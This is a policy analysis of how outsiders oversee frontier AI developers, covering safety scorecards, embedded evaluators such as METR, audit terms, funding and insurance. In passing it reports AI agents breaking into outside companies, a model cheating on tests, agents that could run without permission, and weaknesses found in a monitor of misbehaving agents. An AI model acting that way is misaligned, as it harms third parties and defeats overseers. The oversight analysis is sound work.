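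The two scorecards also disagree about how good the companies are. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B-, while SaferAI gave it only 34%. SaferAI scored an older version, but the gap is probably due more to its stricter standard, which compares AI companies with industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop their methods. Both scorecards show that Anthropic's framework is better than most, but neither shows whether it is good enough.

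It is harder to tell whether individual experts agree, because the Future of Life Institute keeps their grades confidential and publishes only averages. In its summary, the institute mentions that some reviewers found little to judge in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. If three reviewers graded a domain and one raised a company's grade from a C to a B, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.06, which would have been enough to restore OpenAI's C+. The institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain and still keep the reviewers anonymous.

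Wan and colleagues do report agreement for the transparency index, where two scorers independently judged each of 1,300 combinations of company and question and agreed on 89.4%. The average score before companies replied was about 31 out of 100. Two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time, so the scorers did far better than chance. But scorers can agree much more easily on yes-or-no questions about whether a company has published something than on the quality of its plan for controlling superintelligence.

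Two scorers can also agree on a wrong score because both missed a document. For six companies that submitted no report, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat the search. On average, there were 13 questions per company where the agent found relevant information that people had missed, and 8 where it missed information that people had found. People still had to check the agent's findings, since some only looked relevant.

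### Disclosure or safety?

A developer with good private practices but vague documents can score worse than one with poor practices and detailed documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they also acknowledge that they check whether a company describes a process, not whether the process works. xAI scored 75% on their criterion for letting staff raise concerns because it promises in its framework to protect whistleblowers. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to share test results.

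Anthropic has been more cautious in practice than its documents required. In February 2026 it replaced its framework with a version that no longer promised to pause unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on what all developers do. The reviewers marked the change down as a retreat, but in November the company delayed training its next model anyway.

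The transparency index is designed to measure disclosure, and its 2025 results give reason not to treat it as a measure of safety. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, although it does not build the most capable models. Companies that wrote their own reports and spent more time answering the scorers scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures effort.

Gray Swan tested models' behaviour and found that one of Google's models cheated far more often than another, a difference that a single grade for the company could not have shown. In July 2026 the AI Safety Index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company tested for a broad range of dangers. That same month, OpenAI's breach at Hugging Face became public. It had begun in one of OpenAI's own tests. One incident can't refute a grade, and the index's evidence cutoff was 3 June. But the breach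 shows that testing for many dangers does not guarantee that a developer runs the tests safely.

The graders have reasonable replies. The Future of Life Institute says it chose indicators where public evidence shows real differences between companies, and it treats safety benchmarks as a minimum standard. It also acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders need firm public promises to hold companies to, so a vague framework is itself a failing.

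A company's silence about its safety practices is some evidence that they are poor. The evidence would be stronger if disclosure carried no risk, but under SB 53 a precise promise creates a legal risk that a vague one avoids. Scorecards could therefore give separate scores for how strong a company's promises are, whether it kept them, and how much it discloses.

### Do grades change conduct?

The best-documented effect of grading is on disclosure. In 2024, companies disclosed new information in reports written for the transparency index, so Wan and colleagues could verify the new disclosures they had prompted. Several companies gave figures for training compute for the first time, and some set up internal procedures for preparing the reports. In 2025, discussions with the scorers raised the average score by 9.7 points, although part of that came from correcting the scorers' mistakes. The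 effect depends on companies' cooperation, and only 7 submitted reports in 2025, down from 14 in 2024.

The evidence that grades change safety practices is much weaker. Meta rose two places after publishing a fuller framework, but the Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and Europe. Meta may have been responding to those deadlines, to rivals or to its own staff, and no public evidence establishes that its earlier D grade influenced the decision.

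xAI's case shows why the order of events can mislead. The Midas Project criticised the company in February 2025 for failing to keep its Seoul promise, and xAI published a final framework that August. Someone counting improvements after bad grades would include it. But Stelling and colleagues found that the final version had dropped specific danger thresholds that were in the February draft, and had changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. Grok 4, released in July, already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

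An organization that publishes a scorecard could test whether the scores influence companies. SaferAI, for example, could score all 780 combinations of company and criterion in its study, publish a random half of the scores, and check a year later whether companies had improved more on the published half. Because companies can read all the criteria, they might also improve on the unpublished half, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. A clear difference would still be much better evidence of influence than a company's rise in the next edition.

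## Getting access to what developers do not publish

Scorecards depend on what developers choose to publish. An outsider who wants to know how an unreleased model behaves, or whether a safeguard works as described, usually has to persuade the developer to show the evidence. Developers agreed to this more often in 2026, but they still set most of the terms, which determine how much the outsider can conclude and how much of it others can check.

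### From public testing to a desk in the office

METR has had nearly every kind of access, so its past work illustrates what each kind offers.

| Kind of access | Example | What the outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public testing | Any test of a released model | How the model performs on the chosen tasks |
| Testing before release | METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | The same, for a model that customers can't use yet |
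| Review of a company's own report | METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, October 2025 | Whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence |
| Attack on one safeguard | A METR employee's three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its agents, March 2026 | That the safeguard has particular holes, but not that it has no others |
| Study of one question using internal records | METR's eleven weeks on the pace of research at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | An independent estimate, if the records are accurate |
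| Employee-like access | Six METR staff at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Whether daily practice matches the company's claims |

Brundage and colleagues instead sort audits by how much confidence their findings deserve. At the first of their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge one system. Such an audit can show that a claim about a particular model holds up, provided the company didn't hide anything important. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. Testing a released model from an ordinary account doesn't reach AAL-1, because they define an audit as requiring non-public information.

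At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. Such an auditor could find, for example, that the executives who approve releases never see the worst test results. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. Auditors would take less on trust at AAL-3 and less still at AAL-4, where they could rule out any deception large enough to matter. METR's eleven-week study seems closer to AAL-2 in its access, but it did not assess Anthropic's risks as a whole.

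Findings at any level can go out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds. A finding would lapse automatically when those conditions changed, for instance when the developer replaced the model.

### Terms to settle before the work starts

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) sets out what developers should grant to embedded evaluators. It has more than 100 signatories, including the heads of several evaluation organisations. The signatories want the industry to standardise such terms and give AEF-1, the forum's standard of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, as an example. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters of AEF-1.

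Scope comes first, because an evaluator given a narrow question can reach a reassuring answer and miss a problem outside it. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach could examine what the agents did but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Evaluators should therefore ask for the right to widen the scope if they find something unexpected, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

The next term is the evaluators' access to systems and staff. The signatories want evaluators to have access to the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for customers' sensitive data. They also ask for candid one-to-one conversations with staff, because staff may not want to contradict a manager who is present.

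The length of access matters because a company can prepare for a short visit, and the evaluators may have to leave before they can follow up. For continuous coverage, an agreement should last through at least one major release. Repeating the work also helps. METR designed a pilot in early 2026 to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was releasing a model.

That pilot produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to stop. The companies received a draft a week before publication as notice. They had no right to approve the report, although some of METR's earlier agreements had required company approval.

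The pilot's other terms favoured the companies. Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Each could redact any non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies made it less willing to challenge redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment.

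Under the open letter, a company could redact only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. A developer could still classify a great deal as intellectual property, so evaluators should also have the right to say what kind of evidence is missing. METR has sometimes reviewed redactions, and in October 2025 it found Anthropic's redactions to its sabotage report justified on balance. However, METR did not assess whether it was appropriate for Anthropic to summarise internal evidence in its February 2026 risk report without publishing that evidence.

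The signatories want evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues even if their findings embarrass the developer. They say less about termination, although a developer can get rid of a critical evaluator by not renewing the agreement. A good contract would require notice, let the evaluator finish and publish any work in progress, and leave both sides free to explain publicly why the agreement ended.

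### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 28 person-weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. It took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

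METR saw measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, and benchmark scores for internal models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw Anthropic's estimates of how much AI was helping and forecasts for a future model. METR had access to staff numbers and employee surveys too. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

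Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate was for well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether an answer is right. The team would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

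The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025.

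Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the causes, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes an experiment's code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for the chips to run it.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of what might stop the acceleration from continuing, although METR could still publish its conclusion that it saw no obvious obstacle. METR could also disclose that the redactions affected its findings,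 and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number, but readers could not have known how close the figure was to 2.

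### What a reader can still check

Anyone can look for a change of pace in the scores of Anthropic's released models. But Mowshowitz points out that those scores alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change afterwards. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely, but they come from Anthropic. In December, Anthropic published scores for its three strongest internal models, which gives outsiders more to analyse but doesn't show that the scores are accurate.

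Readers can also question METR's explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, using a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress depends on researchers' labour and the compute they use for research:

progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

In this formula, doubling research compute alone speeds up progress by 37%. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so some of the gain that METR attributes to AI may come from the chips. If so, limits on research compute would slow progress more than one would expect from METR's 80% figure. Outsiders can only estimate how quickly Anthropic's research compute grew, so they cannot settle whether the chips contributed to the gain.

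Readers have to trust METR about the interviews and the redacted evidence. They have two reasons to give it some credit. In May 2026 METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the finding did not simply confirm what they already believed. But the estimate is still imprecise. At 1.3 times the old pace, a year brings about 16 months of past progress, and at 3 times it brings three years.

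### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, because it can't publish details that would help attackers or competitors. The team's six members use company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) describes their access as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

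*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions. These terms seem to restrict Anthropic more than those of the eleven-week study, in which it could redact anything that was not public. METR's next reports should show whether the difference matters in practice. Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

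OpenAI described its own arrangement a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Even a two-month delay could mean a report comes out after OpenAI has replaced the model it describes.

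With four assessors, OpenAI comes closer to meeting the open letter's condition that companies bring in several evaluators with different expertise, while METR's access at Anthropic comes closer to the condition that evaluators see what senior employees see. An analyst should therefore ask each evaluator which systems it could not reach before comparing their findings.

METR is the only organisation on both companies' lists, so it is well placed to ask both developers the same questions. It may not publish a comparison, though, because it tried not to invite comparisons between companies in its early-2026 pilot. Outside analysts may have to compare the reports themselves.

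### The White House Accord and what governments see

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

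Anthropic describes its pledge as one to work with outside "auditors or evaluators", so METR's presence might fulfil it even if METR never checks the company against a standard. When the deadline passes, analysts should record whom each company hired, what the auditor can see and whether it can publish. No law penalises a company for missing the deadline, so public attention may be the main pressure to meet it.

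Government institutes have had access that private analysts generally can't get. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic said it had given both institutes versions of its systems with and without safeguards, along with the scores its filters assigned to messages. Testers can use those scores to see how close an attack came to getting through. Government staff can also use classified knowledge to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon.

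Some public bodies receive documents that developers do not publish. California and the EU's AI Office, for example, receive incident reports. But CAISI and AISI got access to Anthropic's systems by agreement and could not demand it. The US Congress can demand documents, and Mowshowitz suggests that it ask for METR's full report and subpoena Anthropic.

### Evidence and authority

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a reasonable objection to all these arrangements. An evaluator who can read every internal document still learns nothing about a danger the company never measured. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

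METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic support part of the objection. The access was unusually deep, but the plausible range still ran from 1.3 to 3, partly because Anthropic's own researchers did not know the answer.

Evaluators get stronger evidence from access when they can run a test. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents, and had found several new weaknesses. OpenAI can repeat those attacks and fix the weaknesses, and a later team can check the repairs. An analyst should therefore look in the report for both what evaluators tested and what staff told them, and give more weight to what they tested.

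Another objection is that embedded evaluators have no authority. Amodei compared them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any power it has. METR lacks the powers of US bank examiners, who have a legal right to see a bank's records and whose agencies can impose fines, order a bank to stop a practice, or remove its executives.

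Gyges wrote before METR's November reports, which revealed more about the speed of Anthropic's research than the company had published. But the point about authority still applies, because Anthropic could decline requests and redact the evidence.

Regulators with legal powers may not use them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The warnings were confidential, so depositors did not know about them. METR, by contrast, can publish its concerns, but a developer that dislikes the result can decline to invite it back. Lawmakers could give evaluators both a legal right of access and permission to publish.

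### Inside information after a listing

Anthropic's stock market listing created a new legal risk for anyone with access to its secrets. *Inside information* is non-public information that a reasonable investor would consider important. The delay to Anthropic's next model probably qualified, since the share price jumped after the announcement. An outside evaluator who knew about the delay beforehand could have broken the law by buying shares or tipping off a friend who did.

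In the US, people who agree to keep information confidential generally may not trade on it or pass it to others who will. The civil penalty can reach three times the profit made or loss avoided. The ban on fraudulent trading also covers shares in private companies, so OpenAI's assessors need to be careful too.

An evaluator should therefore ban everyone with access, and their households, from trading shares in the developer or its major suppliers, investors and rivals. In 2024 a US jury found Matthew Panuwat liable for insider trading because he bought options in a similar company after learning that his employer, a drug company, was about to be sold. Someone who knew that a developer was about to cut its chip orders could face the same accusation for betting against the chipmaker.

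Evaluators also need to limit who can see confidential information. METR gives each non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's output. These rules protect developers' secrets and reduce the number of people who could trade on them. Outsiders may also try to steal the information. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had probed its public systems and, separately, stolen a key for using public models, although it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

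Analysts without a confidentiality agreement face a different restriction, the SEC's Regulation FD. A listed company that deliberately gives important non-public information to brokers, fund managers or shareholders likely to trade must publish it at the same time, or promptly if the disclosure was accidental. Anthropic can still brief METR, because the rule exempts people who have agreed to keep the information confidential. Analysts who sign such an agreement can learn more but cannot freely publish what they learn.

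The rule generally does not cover conversations with reporters, and it probably does not cover those with a non-profit analyst who owns no shares. Company lawyers may still tell executives to say less in private. Alphabet has had to follow the rule throughout Google DeepMind's work on frontier models, and OpenAI will have to if it goes public. Analysts can still ask detailed questions about published documents and rely on mosaic theory.

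An evaluator whose report could move a developer's share price should announce the publication time in advance, publish when the market is closed and give everyone the report at once. The week's notice that METR gave companies in its pilot would be riskier with a listed developer, because everyone who saw the draft would have to avoid trading until the report came out. Subscription firms should be especially careful with information leaked by employees, because sending it to hedge fund clients first could be an illegal tip.

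Developers may now argue that they have to redact anything that could affect their share price. Securities law can justify keeping such information secret until publication but rarely requires permanent redaction, because publishing the information to everyone at once also prevents anyone from having an unfair advantage.

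## Paying for the analysis

METR charged Anthropic nothing for its eleven-week study, so METR's donors paid for the work. Other analysts are paid by readers, governments or the developers they assess. Four questions help compare these arrangements: who chooses the analyst, who can stop paying, who sees the results, and whether the funding could grow enough to cover every frontier developer.

### Where the money comes from now

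Donors fund much of the free analysis. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* includes METR's 2024 tax filing, which shows $13.6 million in revenue, nearly all from donations, and $8.2 million in spending. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses their models for free, and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. Donors often choose the subject of the analysis as well as the organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes a grant for testing whether models can act as autonomous agents, alongside work on misuse at RAND, a research institute.

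Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $50 million in donations since 2022, about 96% of it from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), where Hazell worked. The latest grant, in October 2026, was for $22.7 million. The list leaves out small gifts and contract income, but Epoch AI would still struggle to replace this donor quickly. Large donors may also own stakes in AI developers.

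A newer organisation, AVERI, promotes the auditing of frontier AI. Its founder is Miles Brundage, who led the study of auditing practice. AVERI wanted $13 million to pay 14 people for two years, and had raised $7.5 million when it launched in January 2026.

All such groups find it hard to grow because they compete with developers for staff. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR's main constraint is hiring good researchers, and that fundraising limits hiring because AI companies' pay has risen so fast.

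Subscriptions spread the risk, since a firm with a thousand clients doesn't depend on any one of them. Artificial Analysis charges at least $3,000 a quarter. Anyone can read the highlights of its quarterly report, but only subscribers get the full version. SemiAnalysis, which publishes no accounts, has charged individuals about $500 a year for its newsletter and charges institutions far more for its data. Clients who buy from two services don't always get two independent opinions. For example, PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026), a research note on five frontier developers, uses revenue estimates from Sacra, another research firm.

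The fastest growth has come from selling tests to developers. Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, has raised $250 million from investors, according to The Next Web (2026). It launched its first paid product in September 2025, and Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, about twelve times what METR spent in 2024. Sacra infers from this rapid growth that Arena's early customers were mostly frontier developers and large companies. Arena therefore earns much of its money from companies whose models it ranks, and those companies can stop buying from it.

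Many analysts combine several sources of income. Artificial Analysis also sells "launch support", which offers developers independent validation for a new model. Epoch AI has done paid work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. It favours projects it can publish with full editorial independence, and it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise its clients. These rules can protect a particular report, but a dissatisfied developer can still hire someone else next time.

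Governments can spend more than most donors. Britain gave what became the AI Safety Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 the institute's budget was about £66 million a year. This money does not depend on developers, but ministers can redirect the work. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime.

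Developers have also pooled money voluntarily. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists put more than $10 million into the AI Safety Fund, a research fund connected with the Frontier Model Forum. The companies can choose whether to contribute again, whereas a levy would be compulsory. According to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, has a budget of $1.3 billion from industry fees. No comparable levy pays for analysis of AI developers.

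| Source of money | Example | Who chooses the analyst | Who can stop paying | Who sees the results | Can it grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | METR: $13.6 million in 2024 | Donors | A few large donors | Usually everyone | Only if donors give more |
| Subscriptions | Artificial Analysis: from $3,000 a quarter | Each reader | Each reader | Mostly subscribers | Yes, on topics clients value |
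| Fees from developers | Arena: about $100 million a year | The developer | The developer | Depends on the contract | Yes, quickly |
| Insurers | Car insurers, who fund crash tests | The insurer | The insurer | The insurer, unless it publishes | Yes, if cover is compulsory |
| Industry levy | FINRA: $1.3 billion | The body that runs the levy | Lawmakers | Depends on the law | Yes, with the industry |
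| Government | AISI: about £66 million a year | Ministers or officials | Ministers or lawmakers | The government, then some of the public | Yes, within public budgets |

### The Gujarat experiment

Most of the evidence on issuer-pays ratings comes from comparing companies or periods that may have differed in other ways. A randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, tested more directly what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors.

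From 1996, a court order required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, less than the measurements usually cost. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

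In 2009 the researchers and the regulator took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. They randomly chose about half for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. **Payment from a central pool.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from money raised for the study, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
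3. **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within about ten days.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per plant. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also sent checkers to some of the plants that had kept it. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the checkers found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, in 73% of cases, compared with 19% for the checkers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

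The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system. The improvement therefore can't be explained by honest firms joining the new system and dishonest ones staying out.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator often threatened to close plants that were far over the limit, or cut off their electricity, but seldom did so to plants slightly over. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants that stayed under the old system. Capping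 the highest readings reduces the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

They tentatively estimated the costs of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. Because they introduced the first three parts together, they could not measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new system when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors and checkers might learn to collude.

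Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the regulator still had not introduced on-site back-checks. This omission is serious because Duflo and colleagues had warned that plants could easily undermine higher fees with side payments if nobody checked the auditors' work. Regulators in two other states studied the reform but made no changes.

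### What would carry over to AI developers

The central pool would be the easiest model to apply to frontier AI. If every developer pays into it and a separate body pays the analysts, no developer can punish an unfavorable report by withholding a fee. The fee must also cover the full cost of the work. Even an honest evaluator who gets $50,000 for a job that costs $200,000 will have to skip most of it.

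Random assignment is harder when few organisations can do the work. Gujarat's experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, while perhaps half a dozen groups could examine a frontier developer in depth, and a developer could stay on good terms with all of them. New analysts also need months to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer appointments where auditors need a long time to learn the job. An outside body could assign each analyst for two or three years, excluding those with a conflict of interest. Even without a lottery, this would prevent developers from choosing or dismissing their analysts.

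Back-checks would work well for repeatable tests. A second organisation could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, without telling the first organisation in advance which ones it would pick. Back-checks would not work for a judgment such as whether employees feel free to object to a release, because two analysts might reasonably disagree. Any pay for accuracy should depend only on repeatable measurements. Otherwise it would reward analysts for agreeing with whoever checks them.

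The effect on pollution is the least likely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, whereas California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation for breaking its safety framework. More accurate reports on AI developers might change little unless customers, insurers or lawmakers act on them.

### Should developers hire licensed verifiers?

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a system in which governments set the results they want, such as a low rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to develop better methods. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments cannot write technical rules quickly enough, and that leaving the rules to industry takes important choices away from the public. Clark works at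 Anthropic, which would have to buy these services under the proposal.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, follows a similar plan, with licensed "independent verification organisations" as the auditors. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. They point out that the public learned about that summer's hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them. Anthropic did not notice that its models had broken into three outside companies until it reviewed old records. Freedman and Hadfield also expect the law to create a profession of independent verifiers, since most of the expertise is now inside the developers. Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted similar state laws.

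Gabriel Weil of the Institute for Law & AI objects that developers, who would choose and pay their verifiers, could seek out lenient ones. Supporters reply that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. But officials would need a lot of technical expertise to recognise leniency, and their lack of it was a main reason for using private verifiers. Thomas makes the related criticism that the government would have to run its own tests to check the verifiers' results, duplicating much of their work.

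The Gujarat experiment supports the objection. Its auditors already needed licences and could lose them, yet nearly three in ten of their readings falsely showed compliance. A federal agency watching five verifiers might do better than a state regulator responsible for about 20,000 plants. Still, licensing would be a weak safeguard if nobody repeated the verifiers' tests.

Lawmakers could keep the licences but let a public body assign the verifiers and pay them from a common fund. That would weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, because a verifier could not use a better method to win clients. The public body could restore some of that competition by giving more work to verifiers whose results hold up best in back-checks.

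### The case for insurers

Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, which pays people the developer harms. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses money on claims, and one that overestimates it loses the client to a cheaper rival. The insurer therefore has a reason to judge the risk accurately and to keep monitoring the developer while the policy lasts.

Supporters of licensed verifiers also cite Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers now pay to test their products. Weil replies that fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, because they paid when buildings burned down and so needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Charging manufacturers works now because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt. But a rogue AI agent might attack a company that has never dealt with its developer, and customers' caution does little to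 protect that company. US car insurers are a closer model. They fund a research institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who have no say in which car a driver buys.

Developers change their models much faster than carmakers change their cars, so Weil proposes that insurers renew policies every year and reassess a developer when it starts a new frontier training run or releases a model for anyone to download. Developers that are hard to assess would pay more, which would give them a reason to be open.

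Thomas is less optimistic because of the record of cybersecurity insurance. For decades insurers failed to make their clients safer. They have recently succeeded mainly by getting clients to adopt basic measures, such as installing software updates promptly. Frontier developers already do many of the basics, and their insurers would have to judge much less familiar precautions.

Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers need licensed verifiers first, since they have no trusted way to assess catastrophic risk. Weil agrees that an insurer could pay an independent firm to assess a developer. They mainly disagree about who should be the verifier's client. Weil's choice, the insurer, is better in one respect, because the insurer loses money if the verifier is too lenient. But an insurer has no reason to share what it learns with the public or rival insurers. Weil would therefore require insurers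 to disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

### Losses too large to insure

Insurance gives good incentives only up to the amount the insurer has to pay. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Weil accepts that an AI catastrophe could cost as much. If a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing such a loss, the expected cost to the public is $1.6 billion a year. Thomas gives $500 million as the most that the whole US pool of private nuclear insurers provides. If the developer has a policy of that size, its insurer expects to pay only $50,000 a year for this risk.

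Suppose an extra inspection costing $1 million a year would halve the risk. The public would gain $800 million a year, but the insurer would save only $25,000, so it would not pay for the inspection.

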